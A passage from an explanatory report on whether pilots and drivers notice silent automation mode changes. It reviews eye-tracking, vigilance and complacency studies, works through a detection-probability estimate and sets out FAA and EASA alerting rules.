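The most informative event in the study involved a real mode. VNAV (vertical navigation) makes the aircraft follow the climbs and descents programmed before departure. In one of its several submodes, VNAV PTH ("path"), the aircraft starts down by itself at the programmed descent point. In another, VNAV ALT ("altitude"), it stays level and flies past that point.

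The researchers arranged for each pilot to be in VNAV ALT during cruise. A pilot who understood the display had plenty of time and an obvious reason to restore VNAV PTH. Four of the 20 pilots made sure they were in the right mode before the descent point. Nine others looked at "VNAV ALT" during cruise and did nothing. The remaining seven either never looked at it or had a gap in their eye-tracking data.

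Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, add that many of the pilots were surprised when the aircraft failed to descend and did not understand why. They leave open whether the nine had missed which submode was active or had read it correctly without knowing what it would do. The first explanation is plausible because the labels "VNAV ALT" and "VNAV PTH" both begin with "VNAV", so a pilot who glances up to confirm that the aircraft is in VNAV would see that word in either submode.

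This test is more convincing than the one with false mode names because the pilot had to act, and the outcome showed whether the pilot had done so. It also gives less support to the idea that pilots only need to look more often, since at least nine of the 16 failures came after the pilot had looked. A more conspicuous signal might have alerted the other seven. It could have helped the nine if they had misread the three letters, but not if they had misunderstood the mode.

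### Calling out the change

Many airlines require pilots to say each mode change aloud, so that both pilots know about it. A pilot is meant to notice the change, confirm it on the annunciator and then call it out. Björklund, Alfredson and Dekker tested in 2006 whether crews do this, and Mumaw and colleagues summarise the results. Six crews flew a Boeing 737 simulator from Amsterdam to London twice, with the pilots swapping roles for the second flight.

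The modes changed 521 times in the 12 flights, or about 43 times per flight. The crews formally called out 146 of these changes and mentioned another 44 to each other. Nobody mentioned the remaining 331, nearly two thirds of the total.

The order of events matters more than the number of call-outs. Only 32 of the 146 call-outs came after the pilot looked at the annunciator. In the other 114, the pilot called out the change first. Of the 44 informal remarks, seven followed a look. So crews looked and then made a formal call-out for about 6% of all mode changes.

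A pilot who announces a mode without reading the display is presumably announcing the mode he or she selected or expects to see. That will usually be correct, but the call-out procedure exists for the times when the automation does something else, and then the call-out would pass the first pilot's mistake to the second. Because pilots can usually make correct call-outs without reading the display, a voice recording full of them is weak evidence that a crew was reading its displays.

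For 40% of the 418 changes with usable eye-tracking data, pilots did not look at the annunciator within 20 seconds. This is close to the 747-400 result, although the aircraft, airlines and task differed and the 737 crews were flying an ordinary trip. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that pilots do not reliably confirm mode changes by eye and are probably unaware of many of them.

### Whether the second pilot covers the gap

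How much an airliner's second pilot reduces missed changes depends on whether the two pilots miss the same ones. If each missed 40% of changes and their misses were unrelated, only 16% of changes would go unnoticed by both. If they neglected the same display at the same times, the figure would stay near 40%.

In *Concurrent Pilot Instrument Monitoring in the Automated Multi-Crew Airline Cockpit* (2017), Jarvis recorded the eye movements of both pilots in 17 Boeing 737 crews from two large UK airlines. Each crew flew four arrivals into Heathrow in a full-motion simulator, two with the autopilot on and two with it off. The pilots took turns flying and monitoring. Jarvis analysed 375 seconds of each arrival and compared the attitude display with the navigation display, which shows where the aircraft is heading.

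| Average time spent looking, out of 375 seconds | Autopilot off | Autopilot on |
|---|---|---|
| Flying pilot, attitude display | 212.8 s | 47.8 s |
| Monitoring pilot, attitude display | 58.5 s | 39.8 s |
| Flying pilot, navigation display | 18.0 s | 52.5 s |
| Monitoring pilot, navigation display | 36.4 s | 50.5 s |

The drop in the first row is unsurprising, since a pilot wouldn't be expected to stare at the attitude display while the autopilot is flying. The important result is that when the flying pilot looked less at the attitude display, the monitoring pilot did too, and both turned to the navigation display. Jarvis found no significant difference between the two pilots on either display with the autopilot on. Together they spent about 271 seconds on the attitude display with the autopilot off and about 88 seconds with it on.

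Jarvis suggests that both pilots may therefore share the same weaknesses in monitoring. This also matters for how investigators explain accidents. In 1994, the NTSB reported inadequate monitoring or cross-checking in 31 of 37 major accidents in which the crew played a part. Jarvis objects that nobody knew where those crews had been looking. When a crew missed something, the investigators inferred bad monitoring, which assumes that a competent crew would have seen it. If two competent pilots ordinarily look at the same things, a missed indication may reflect normal practice.

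The study only partly supports this argument. Jarvis measured how long pilots looked at the attitude and navigation displays, and did not test whether either pilot caught a mode change. Total times also cannot show whether the pilots looked at the same display at the same moment, because two people could each look at the attitude display for 40 seconds without ever overlapping. Someone estimating detection rates can safely conclude that a second observer with the same training, displays and current task will add less than multiplying 40% by 40% suggests.

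### Looking, noticing, understanding and acting

The pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" and flew on show that "did the operator see it?" is several questions. Mumaw and Billman describe a sequence of fixation, awareness, understanding, prediction and action. Four stages are enough for judging a display.

| Stage | What has to happen | Evidence that it happened | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
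| Looking | The eyes rest on the indication | Eye tracking | Attention may be elsewhere |
| Noticing | The operator takes in that the state has changed | An unprompted remark, or a correct answer when the experimenter hides the display and asks what it showed | People may notice and say nothing; a question may prompt them to start checking |
| Understanding | The operator knows what the system will now do | A prediction, or a test of how the mode works | Knowledge that comes out in a test may not come to mind in time |
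| Acting | The operator does what the new state requires, in time | Control inputs and the path of the aircraft | The action may be right by luck or habit |

Each stage can fail after the one before has succeeded, and each failure has a different remedy.

Mumaw and Billman wrote their paper because airline trainers had begun to use eye tracking as the main test of monitoring. They accept that eye tracking is useful but object to relying on it alone. In their view, a missing fixation is fairly good evidence that the operator did not become aware of the indication, but a fixation is much weaker evidence that the operator did.

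Some of their reasons concern people who aren't attending to what they are looking at. Pilots' minds wander during quiet periods, and a pilot listening to a complicated clearance over the radio may look at a display without reading it. Other reasons concern people who attend to a scene but still miss part of it. In an experiment by Simons and Chabris, almost half the viewers who were following one element of a video failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through it. Mumaw and Billman think something similar happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, when a visual check of the flaps did not reveal that they were set wrongly for take-off.

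They also mention accidents in which a disoriented pilot held the nose down while a recorded voice warned of terrain, sometimes for as long as ten seconds. They cite Tatarstan Airlines flight 363 as an example of this kind of fixed attention. An alarm can also go unnoticed, so the four stages apply to hearing as much as to sight.

Eye tracking can also count a change as missed when the pilot noticed it. People pick up movement at the edge of their vision, and a pilot may register the other pilot's hand on a control or a number scrolling quickly without looking directly at it. This error is probably small for mode names, because a pilot might detect the green box appearing from the corner of an eye but would normally have to look at the letters to read them.

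Glare, vibration, eye colour and poor calibration can all cause errors in eye-tracking recordings, and different software can extract different fixations from the same data. Mumaw and colleagues warn that glances at small areas of a display are harder to identify reliably. The annunciator is a narrow strip next to instruments that pilots look at constantly, so a slight calibration error could cause a glance at one to be recorded as a glance at the other.

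Mumaw and Billman suggest that control actions may be the "gold standard" of evidence, because a pilot who does the right thing has usually passed through all the earlier stages. That holds when the action has no other likely explanation, as when a pilot restores VNAV PTH in cruise, which is very unlikely to happen by accident. The evidence is weaker when a standard procedure calls for the same action. In Sarter and Woods's earlier study, one pilot got everything right by rote, and an evaluator who scored only actions would have passed that pilot.

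In the best test scenario, operators who miss the change act visibly differently from those who notice it. The 747-400 study came close to this by combining eye tracking with the pilots' actions and a test of their knowledge afterwards. Eye tracking can then help locate the failure. If a pilot fails to act and never looked at where the change appeared, the display and the pilot's habits are the first things to examine. If the pilot looked there repeatedly, the label or the training is more likely to be at fault.

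### How far the flight deck figures apply elsewhere

The two studies of mode changes tested a total of 32 pilots in simulators, on displays designed in the 1980s and 1990s. The four successes out of 20 in the VNAV ALT event are compatible with a true success rate from about 6% to 44%. Björklund and colleagues also had no usable eye tracking for 103 of their 521 mode changes, and Mumaw and colleagues give looking times for only 17 of the 20 pilots on the 747-400.

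It is hard to say which way a simulator biases the result. Pilots know they are being watched, which probably makes them more careful. But in the 747-400 study they also dealt with more complications in an hour than most flights bring, which may have left them less time to check. The agreement between that study and the ordinary 737 flights is stronger evidence than either result alone, and it makes 30% to 40% a reasonable starting point for airliners of that period. There is no good reason to apply the figure to a ship's bridge or a control room without testing it there.

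Not every unread mode change is a hazard. A crew that leaves four in ten changes unread on a flight with 43 of them misses about 17 and normally lands without trouble. The pilots expect most of those changes, and the aircraft does what they want. Mumaw and colleagues cite a study of 12 crews in which some pilots went more than 30 seconds without looking at one of the main flight displays, with no overall harm to their performance. A high miss rate matters for the changes in the inventory that are both unexpected and harmful, because it means a designer cannot rely on a passive display to bring them to anyone's attention.

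### Driving automation that fails without a warning

Drivers have far less training than airline pilots and far less time to react. In *Engaging in NDRTs affects drivers’ responses and glance patterns after silent automation*, Louw, Kuo and colleagues (2019) tested how drivers cope when the automation switches itself off and only a status display shows the change. NDRTs are non-driving-related tasks, such as reading a message.

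Thirty ordinary drivers drove in a motion simulator at the University of Leeds. On a three-lane motorway, the car steered itself and kept to 70 miles per hour while the drivers kept their hands off the wheel and their feet off the pedals. Each person made two automated drives of about 12 minutes. On both drives, they had to read aloud words that appeared on some of the roadside signs, which kept their eyes on the road for part of the time. On one of the drives, they also had to find and touch the upward-pointing arrow in a grid of arrows on a screen in the centre of the car, as many times as possible, with a score to beat.

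The automation failed six times on each drive, three times on bends and three on straight road. No sound or message announced the failure. The dashboard stopped showing the automation as engaged, and the steering wheel angle shifted by 0.2 degrees, so the car began to drift very slightly. Louw and colleagues had tested this movement beforehand to make sure it was hard to detect.

The drivers took back control after all 360 failures, but they had advantages that the pilots lacked. The researchers had told them that the automation would fail without warning. Failures came every one to three minutes, and the drivers reacted faster with practice, averaging 2.21 seconds for the first failure of a series and 1.57 seconds for the third. Most importantly, a car that nobody is steering soon leaves its lane, whereas an annunciator can show the wrong word for several minutes without any effect on the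 aircraft.

The difference between bends and straight road supports the idea that drivers were responding to the movement. They took over in 1.52 seconds on average when the failure happened on a bend, where the car's heading soon disagreed with the road, and in 2.41 seconds on a straight. The eye-tracking data point the same way. In the ten seconds before a failure, when the drivers had no arrows task, 19% of their fixations fell on the area containing the status display. In the two seconds after it, the share rose to 33%. With the arrows task it rose from 9% to 25%. It looks as though drivers felt or saw something odd and then turned to the display to find out what had happened. (The area also included the steering wheel and the driver's lap, so some of those glances were probably for the wheel.)

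In 50 of the 356 cases with complete data, the driver took over too late, and the centre of the car crossed into the next lane before the driver had things under control and switched the automation back on. Thirty-five of these cases happened on drives with the arrows task (roughly one in five) and 15 on drives without it (roughly one in twelve). Louw and colleagues also report that the task significantly slowed the drivers' reactions. They give average times of 1.49 and 2.18 seconds but seem to have switched the conditions, since the shorter time is given for the condition they call slower. At 70 miles per hour, a car travels about 20 metres in the difference between the two times.

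Bends accounted for 32 of the 50 excursions, even though drivers reacted faster there. The car reached the edge of its lane sooner on a bend, and correcting its course took more effort. Comparing only reaction times would have made bends look safer, which is a good reason to record how soon harm could follow along with any estimate of how quickly people notice.

In the 15 excursions without the arrows task, about three quarters of the drivers' fixations before the failure were on the road ahead, so watching the road is not enough either. Louw and colleagues compare this with a test-track study by Victor and colleagues (2018), in which more than a quarter of drivers hit a stationary car or a garbage bag while looking at it. Those drivers had passed the first of the four stages but failed at a later one.

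### What an alarm would have added

These experiments all measure how people respond to a silent change, but not how much an alarm would help. Louw and colleagues did not include a condition with an alarm for the drivers, and neither the 747-400 study nor the 737 study presented the same mode change both silently and with an alarm.

Comparing separate experiments can wrongly suggest that drivers respond faster without a signal. Louw and colleagues quote average take-over times from a review by Zhang and colleagues (2018) of 93 studies, most of which gave drivers an explicit request to take over. The averages were 2.54 seconds for drivers with no other task and 3.12 seconds for drivers busy with one that occupied their eyes and hands. The drivers at Leeds, who got no request, were faster in both conditions. Louw and colleagues think their drivers were anticipating the failures, and expect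 that people on real roads would respond more slowly and miss more of them. A fair comparison would test the same failure with and without a signal, using drivers who had no particular reason to expect a failure.

### Whether drivers know which mode is active

A car can now offer several kinds of automation, and the driver's duties depend on which one is on. In Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must keep watching the road, even if the version allows hands-free driving. In Level 3, the car does all the driving under certain conditions, and the driver may look away until the car signals the driver to take over. BMW has announced that it has approval to offer both levels in one car. A driver who believes the car is in Level 3 when it is in Level 2 may start to read instead of watching the road.

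Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, examine how researchers measure whether drivers know which mode is active. They report no new experiment and know of no established standard method for measuring this. Researchers also define this knowledge differently. Some count only knowledge of the active mode, while others include knowledge of all the modes the car has.

Most researchers infer what drivers know from what they do. They record where drivers look, whether they pick up a phone and how they react when the automation makes a mistake, and some add a questionnaire. If the behaviour suits the mode, the researchers conclude that the driver knew the mode. Plum and Shi show how this inference can fail. In their example, a driver answers a text message while using a Level 2 system. The driver may think the car is in Level 3, or may know it is in Level 2 and decide that the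 message matters more. A clearer mode display could help only in the first case.

A driver who is mistaken about the mode can also appear to know it in a study that scores behaviour, because the driver may keep watching the road out of habit or because the car keeps warning drivers who look away. Plum and Shi therefore want researchers to combine several measures and rule out other explanations for what they observe.

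Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) distinguish between knowing what each mode does and knowing which one is active, which closely matches the difference between understanding and noticing. A driver can know the manual by heart and still misread the dashboard, or read the dashboard correctly but believe that "assist" means the car will cope with anything. An experiment has to test both, because a new icon may help drivers see which mode is active without correcting what they believe that mode does.

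Evidence from ordinary driving is even scarcer. Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues (2021), in *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation*, reviewed 103 papers published since 2011: 42 on driving, 45 on aviation and 16 on robots. Most of the experiments were done in simulators or laboratories. They found only one long-term study of people using the automation in their daily lives, which followed Tesla drivers for six months. Most of the research therefore comes from sessions too short to show what people do once they have stopped expecting the automation to fail.

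## Estimating the chance that a silent change is noticed in time

Airline pilots leave a third or more of mode changes unread, but that figure comes from one display in one kind of aircraft. To estimate the chance that a change on another display is noticed in time, a designer needs to know how often the operator looks at the place where the change appears, how likely the operator is to understand the change after looking, and how much time there is before harm follows. The inventory of changes lists the time available for each one. Psychologists have studied the other two quantities for decades, mostly with people watching dials.

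### What draws the eyes to a display

In the 1960s John Senders used a rule from communications engineering to predict how often people look at an instrument. To reconstruct a wave from separate samples, an engineer must take at least two samples per cycle of its fastest component. Senders proposed that the same applies to a person monitoring a moving pointer. If the pointer's movement contains frequencies up to W cycles per second (its bandwidth), the person should look at least 2W times per second. The rule therefore predicts few looks at a slow pointer and none at one that never moves.

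*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) describes how Senders tested this. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days and pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a limit. Looks per second rose with bandwidth, W, in almost a straight line, 0.05 + 2.44W, close to the prediction. In later experiments with six dials and five high school students, the line was much flatter, at 0.18 + 0.61W. By that formula, the students looked at the fastest pointer about once every two seconds, half as often as the theory required, and at the slowest about once every five seconds, three times as often as required. Senders thought they might have been forgetting what the slow dials showed.

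Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students and got similar results. They also recorded pointer and eye movements together, which Senders's equipment could not do. The students' chance of looking at a dial depended on the angle and speed of its pointer at that moment, so they were using what they saw to decide when to look again, rather than looking at regular intervals.

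Neither habit helps much with a mode name. The name may stay the same through hours of cruise, so the pilot has little reason to look at it. The pilot can see a pointer creeping towards its limit, but a mode name shows no sign that a change is coming. "ALT" looks the same one second before altitude hold disengages as it did an hour earlier.

Bandwidth doesn't account for how important an instrument is. Another early researcher, Jaime Carbonell, modeled instruments as a queue for the operator's attention. In his model, the risk of ignoring an instrument is the chance that it has gone out of limits multiplied by the harm that missing it would cause. That risk grows with the time since the last look, and the best strategy is to look at the instrument with the highest risk.

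Christopher Wickens and his colleagues later combined these ideas in a model called SEEV, for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *A Computational Implementation of a Human Attention Guiding Mechanism in MIDAS v5*, built it into NASA software that simulates pilots. It scores each area the pilot might look at next:

P(look) = s × S − ef × EF + ex × EX + v × V

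The capital letters describe the display and the situation, and the small letters are weights for how strongly each factor guides the operator's eyes.

| Term | What it means | How Gore and colleagues set it |
|---|---|---|
| Salience (S) | How strongly an event stands out | 1 for a change that does not brighten the display, 2 for one that does, 3 if something also moves, 4 for flashing |
| Effort (EF) | The work of moving the eyes or head there | The angle from the current point of gaze divided by 90 degrees, up to a maximum of 1 |
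| Expectancy (EX) | How often the operator expects something to change there | None, low, moderate or high, scored from 0 to 1 |
| Value (V) | How much the area matters to the tasks in hand | The importance of each task times the relevance of the area to it, added up |

To illustrate the value term, suppose avoiding a collision has an importance of 0.8 and holding speed and heading has an importance of 0.2. The front window has a relevance of 0.6 to the first task and 0.1 to the second, so its value is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.5. The main flight display has a relevance of 0 to the first task and 0.4 to the second, so its value is only 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. A display can therefore lose most of its value just because the operator takes on a more urgent task.

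The result is a score, not a probability, because a flashing light alone can contribute 4 if its weight is 1. With equal weights, a mode name that changes without brightening scores 1 for salience. In quiet cruise it scores almost nothing for expectancy, and its score for value depends on whether the pilot is doing anything that involves the mode. If the name flashed, its salience score would exceed the other terms combined, so the pilot would not need to expect the change to notice it.

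Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, report that SEEV accounted for 75% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time across the flight deck of a Boeing 747 simulator. They then extended the model to estimate whether pilots notice an event. A simulated eye moves around the flight deck thousands of times, and the software records how long the eye takes to land on the event. The event counts as missed if the eye takes more than 7.5 seconds.

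The researchers' only firm reason for choosing 7.5 seconds was that it best fitted an earlier experiment on simulated annunciator changes. The model's predictions were all within 14 percentage points of the miss rates in other simulator studies, but the researchers compared only six rates. The model is useful for comparing two layouts of a display, but less suited to deciding whether operators will miss 30% or 40% of the changes on one of them.

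### Why people miss what is in front of them

Norman Mackworth ran the classic experiment on long watches in the 1940s, after Britain's air force found that radar operators were missing targets. His volunteers watched a hand step round a blank clock face once a second. Twelve times in each half hour, at irregular intervals, the hand jumped two steps at once, and they had to press a key when they saw it. Over the two-hour watch, they missed about one double jump in six during the first half hour and more than one in four in each half hour after that. This decline in the detection of rare signals during a watch is called the vigilance decrement. Mumaw and Billman cite research in which it appeared within 15 minutes.

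In 1983, the engineering psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge expected that people who monitor for long periods would need sounds to alert them when something had gone wrong, as Strauch explains in *Ironies of Automation*, a tribute to her work. She also recognized that somebody must then monitor the alarm in case it fails.

Airline pilots have more to do than Mackworth's volunteers, but in the United States they can be on duty for up to 14 hours. Mumaw and colleagues conclude that nobody can stay focused on the flight path for that long, and that urging pilots to stay vigilant will not work.

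People miss rare targets more often, even when they haven't been watching for long. Jeremy Wolfe and his colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images of cluttered objects for a tool missed about 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Because of this low-prevalence effect, participants in a display test where the dangerous change happens often will probably notice it more reliably than operators who meet it once in a career.

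A person can also look at the right place and miss a change. In an experiment on change blindness by Daniel Simons and Daniel Levin, a stranger stopped pedestrians to ask for directions. Two people then carried a door between the stranger and the pedestrian, and a different person took the stranger's place behind it. About half the pedestrians carried on with the conversation without noticing. Because they hadn't seen the switch, they would have had to compare the new person with their memory of the old one. A pilot who looks at the annunciator after the green box has gone must also rely on memory, because the display no longer marks the word as new. With inattentional blindness, as in the gorilla video, people can miss even something that appears while they are watching.

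Mind-wandering also makes pilots less likely to notice a change. In a 2015 study reported by Mumaw and Billman, Stephen Casner and Jonathan Schooler found that pilots sometimes thought about other things while monitoring, such as a holiday or their family. The pilots seemed able to hold these thoughts off when they expected a short, important period of monitoring. That protects them during a planned level-off, but not when the automation changes mode unexpectedly.

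A pooled analysis of 25 flight simulator studies by Wickens, Hooey and colleagues gives some idea of the combined effect. In each study, something unexpected happened, such as an aircraft straying onto the runway or a warning light coming on. The pilots missed 32% of these events on average. They missed 50% of events outside the window when the event was the first surprise of the experiment, and 23% when they had already experienced one. They missed 41% of events on the instruments, whether or not they had already experienced a surprise.

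The lack of improvement on the instruments surprised the researchers, and it may only reflect which studies fell into each group. If the result is real, a recent failure makes pilots more alert in general but does not make them read their instruments better. Some of the events on the instruments were warnings, so the figure does not measure silent changes alone.

Operators can also notice a change without looking at a display. In *Pilot problem detection during manual and automated flight* (van den Eijkel, Landman and colleagues, 2025), 20 professional pilots flew a simulated light aircraft while ice gradually built up on it, with no alarm or instrument indication. With the autopilot on, the only early sign was the control column moving slowly forward as the autopilot compensated. Twelve pilots noticed the problem from the column, and the other eight found out when the aircraft began to stall.

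Most of the difference came from whether the pilots were holding the column. Two of the 13 who were holding it noticed only at the stall, compared with six of the seven who were not. The pilots chose whether to hold it, so the more careful ones may have done so, but the gap is large. An estimate based only on looking would have missed that pilots can notice a change by feeling the column move, which they cannot do on aircraft whose controls do not move with the autopilot.

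Flying by hand was not a reliable safeguard either. Two pilots unknowingly corrected for the ice and noticed it only when the aircraft stalled. In a second scenario, an engine gradually lost power and a gauge showed the loss. Pilots noticed after about 20 seconds, whether or not the autopilot was on.

### Checking reliable automation less

A different kind of lapse develops when automation seems to be working. In *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992) gave 24 adults three tasks on one screen: keeping a target centred with a joystick, moving fuel between tanks, and supervising software that monitored four gauges. Sixteen times in each ten-minute block, a pointer shifted away from the middle of its gauge. The software usually detected the shift, lit a red light and corrected it. When it failed, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the person had ten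 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 malfunctions in every block, either 14 or 9. For the others, it alternated between 14 and 9. After the fourth block, the people whose software alternated detected more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed. Those whose software had constant reliability detected far fewer, about a third on average according to later reviews. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but they did in every block after that.

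*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reports what appears to be the same experiment and a second one in which supervising the gauges was the only task. In the second experiment, people detected the failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. So people could still see failures when the automation was reliable, but they missed them when they had other work to do and nothing in the automation's behaviour had prompted them to change their habits.

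The software in this experiment was much less reliable than any autopilot, since even the better version missed one malfunction in eight. The researchers suggested that complacency could also limit operators' performance when much more reliable automation, such as software that catches 99% to 100% of malfunctions, fails completely. Most automation in service is more reliable and more consistent than the experimental software, so its operators work in conditions closest to those of the group that did badly.

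### A worked estimate

Suppose a silent change leads to harm in ten minutes. The operator looks at the display at random times, once every five minutes on average, and has a 30% chance of understanding the change at each look. These numbers are illustrative. The time to harm could come from the inventory, the rate of looking from an eye tracker, and the chance of understanding from a simulator test.

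"At random" means that a look is equally likely in any minute, however recent the last one was. *On Senders's models of visual sampling behavior* lists a random model of this general kind among the three that Senders developed. If looks are random in this sense and an operator makes n of them on average in the time available, the chance of making none is e^−n. Here n is 2, so the chance of at least one look is 1 − e^−2, or 0.86.

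The chance of detection depends on whether an operator who misreads the display once can understand it at a later look. If each look has an independent 0.3 chance of success, the operator has on average 2 × 0.3 = 0.6 successful looks in ten minutes, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^−0.6, or 0.45. But an operator who does not know what a label means will misread it every time. If 30% of operators understand the display at the first look and the rest never do, the chance of detection is 0.3 × 0.86, or 0.26, where 0.86 is the chance of looking at least once in the ten minutes.

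Changing one assumption at a time shows which of them matter.

| Assumption changed | At least one look in time | Detected, if each look is a fresh chance | Detected, if a misreading persists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.26 |
| Looks come every 2.5 minutes | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.29 |
| A look leads to understanding 60% of the time | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.52 |
| Harm follows in 5 minutes | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

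If each look gives the operator an independent chance to notice the change, looking twice as often helps exactly as much as making the display twice as easy to understand. If an operator who misreads the display once keeps misreading it, looking more often achieves almost nothing, because detection cannot exceed 30%. A designer who does not know which case applies should improve the label or the training first, because that helps in both cases.

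The grounding of the Royal Majesty suggests that misreadings persist. Its officers read coordinates every hour from the small screen that displayed "DR" for about 33 hours. If each reading had given them even an independent 10% chance of noticing the letters, the chance of missing them every time would have been only 3%. A single case can't settle the matter, because investigators study the ships that run aground and not the ones whose officers notice in time. But the pilots who looked at "VNAV ALT" during cruise and did nothing are further evidence that misreadings persist.

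Assuming that looks come at random probably overestimates the chance of one in time. Operators look less when they are absorbed in something else, which may last longer than the time available. Suppose that half the time the operator looks every two and a half minutes on average, and the other half is too busy to look at all during the ten minutes available. The overall average is still one look every five minutes, but the chance of a look in time falls from 0.86 to 0.49. The crew of Eastern 401 were too occupied with a failed light to check their altitude, and an average taken over the whole flight would not have shown this.

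The available time must also cover the response. If the operator needs three minutes to diagnose the problem and act, only seven of the ten minutes are left for noticing it. The chance that the operator looks in that time is 0.75, and the two estimates of detection fall to 0.34 and 0.23.

### Whether a missed change means complacency

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that results like those of Parasuraman and his colleagues do not show complacency. An operator who looks at one display has less time for the others, and so should seldom check one that rarely fails. Even an operator who divides attention perfectly will therefore miss some failures. On this view, operators are complacent only if they check less often than the best strategy requires, and a missed signal does not show that they did. *Complacency*, an article by the safety consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their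 complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for failing to detect signals.

A good deal of evidence supports them. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues told their participants to concentrate on the joystick and fuel tasks, and scored them on the failures they caught, without comparing how often they looked with an ideal rate. When the gauges were the only task, looking at them took no time from other tasks, and people detected the failures very well. People also adjust their looking to what is at stake. Eisma and colleagues describe experiments by Michael Fleetwood in which the time people spent on a dial depended on how many points it was worth and how long they had to wait to see it.

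*Inattention to Rare Events* (Mackowiak and Wiederholt, 2011) presents an economic model of planning with a similar result. In the model, people who can process only a limited amount of information are unprepared for unlikely situations, especially when the right action in those situations has little to do with the right action in normal times.

Field studies of nuclear power plants also suggest that "complacent" is the wrong word for many operators. Randall Mumaw, Emilie Roth, Kim Vicente and Catherine Burns watched control room crews at work and reported in 2000 that the crews monitored actively. The crews' main difficulty was picking out what mattered from many indications that were changing or already abnormal, and they altered the control room to make this easier. Operators would leave the door of a chart recorder open as a reminder to check it, or set an alarm close to a reading's current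 value so that it would sound for a change that would otherwise have been silent.

For such operators, an estimate based on random looks would understate the chance that they notice a change they have thought of. It may still be right for other changes, because operators do not set reminders for changes they do not know can happen. The studies also describe how operators monitor but do not measure how many changes they miss.

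Rational sampling does not explain all of Parasuraman and his colleagues' results. Participants whose software always caught 9 of the 16 malfunctions had seven left to find in every ten minutes, while those with alternating reliability had between four and five on average. Yet the group with seven detected a smaller share than the alternating group, and did no better than the group with only two to find. If operators were matching how often they looked to the failure rate, the group with seven should have looked most often and detected a larger share. The groups were small, so finding no difference between the groups with two and seven failures is weak evidence by itself.

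The argument also depends on how much harm a missed failure would do. Carbonell's model multiplies the chance of a failure by the harm it would do, so a very rare failure can still deserve regular checks if it could destroy the aircraft. An operator who neglects those checks may be sampling badly.

To tell the two accounts apart, researchers would have to record how often operators check the automation and compare that with a rate calculated beforehand from the chance of failure, the penalty for a miss and the loss from interrupting other work. They could then raise the penalty for a miss while keeping the failure rate the same. Operators who are sampling sensibly should check more often as soon as they learn of the new penalty, whereas complacent operators would carry on much as before. The researchers could also make the automation less reliable without announcing it. Sensible samplers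 should then check more often after catching a failure or two.

Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues ran something close to that second test when they switched the software off entirely for the last 20 minutes. The people who were used to constant reliability improved but did not catch up with the others, so they were adjusting to the evidence only partly.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies the first part of the approach to data from earlier experiments. In its model, the best sampling strategy is the same however reliable the automation is, yet people whose automation was constantly and highly reliable sampled in a way that incurred larger penalties. This favours complacency as the explanation, provided the model's penalties for looking and for missing a change are right. Those penalties are easy to define for a computer task with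 a fixed scoring system but much harder to define for a ship's bridge.

The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If operators already sample the displays sensibly, urging them to check one more often will make them neglect something else. It would be better to make each check quicker or bring the change to their attention. If they have become complacent, practice with occasional failures might restore their checking, as the results with alternating reliability suggest.

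## Deciding which changes need an alarm

When operators are unlikely to notice a change in time, a designer can make the display clearer or add an alarm. Every new alarm competes with the existing ones for operators' attention, so the decision depends on the whole set of alarms as well as the change itself. Aviation regulators and the process industries, such as refineries and chemical plants, have written rules for deciding whether to add an alarm.

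### What aviation rules require

The FAA's *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022) is the US rule on alarms in airliners. It sets three alarm levels, based on how soon the crew must know about a condition and respond to it.

| Level | When the crew must know | When the crew must respond |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately |
| Caution | Immediately | Later |
| Advisory | Not necessarily at once | Later, if at all |

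The FAA requires warnings and cautions, but not advisories, to reach the crew through at least two senses. Its guide to meeting this requirement, *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), recommends putting advisories where the crew periodically looks for information. An advisory about a mode change may be little better than a changed mode name, because both depend on the pilot looking.

Manufacturers must also minimise false alarms and nuisance alarms, and EASA's *CS 25.1321 Arrangement and visibility* sets the same requirement in Europe. A nuisance alarm reports a condition that is real but does not matter at the time. Whether a condition matters can depend on the rest of the system. In the FAA guide's example, a sensor failure may not need an alarm if the system has several sensors, but it does if the system has only one. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX used one sensor at a time, so a failure of that sensor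 arguably needed an alarm even though the aircraft carried two.

A separate rule, the eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, covers the autopilot and autothrottle. If the autopilot disengages, each pilot must get a visible and audible warning distinct from every other cockpit warning. If the autothrottle disengages, each pilot must get a caution. For a mode change, the manufacturer only has to indicate the new mode. It must also indicate armed modes, transitions and reversions (when the automation falls back to another mode by itself).

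A selector switch shows what someone asked the automation to do, which may differ from what it is doing, so the switch's position does not count as an indication. The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) contained this restriction nearly four months before a light at Three Mile Island misled operators by showing the command sent to a valve rather than the valve's actual position.

The law therefore requires an alarm when the autopilot switches off, but only a display when it changes mode. The disengagement rule would not have required an alarm when the crew of Flight 401 lost altitude hold, because their autopilot stayed on. Another clause of the same rule is more relevant to that accident, because it forbids an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when a pilot pushes the controls against it.

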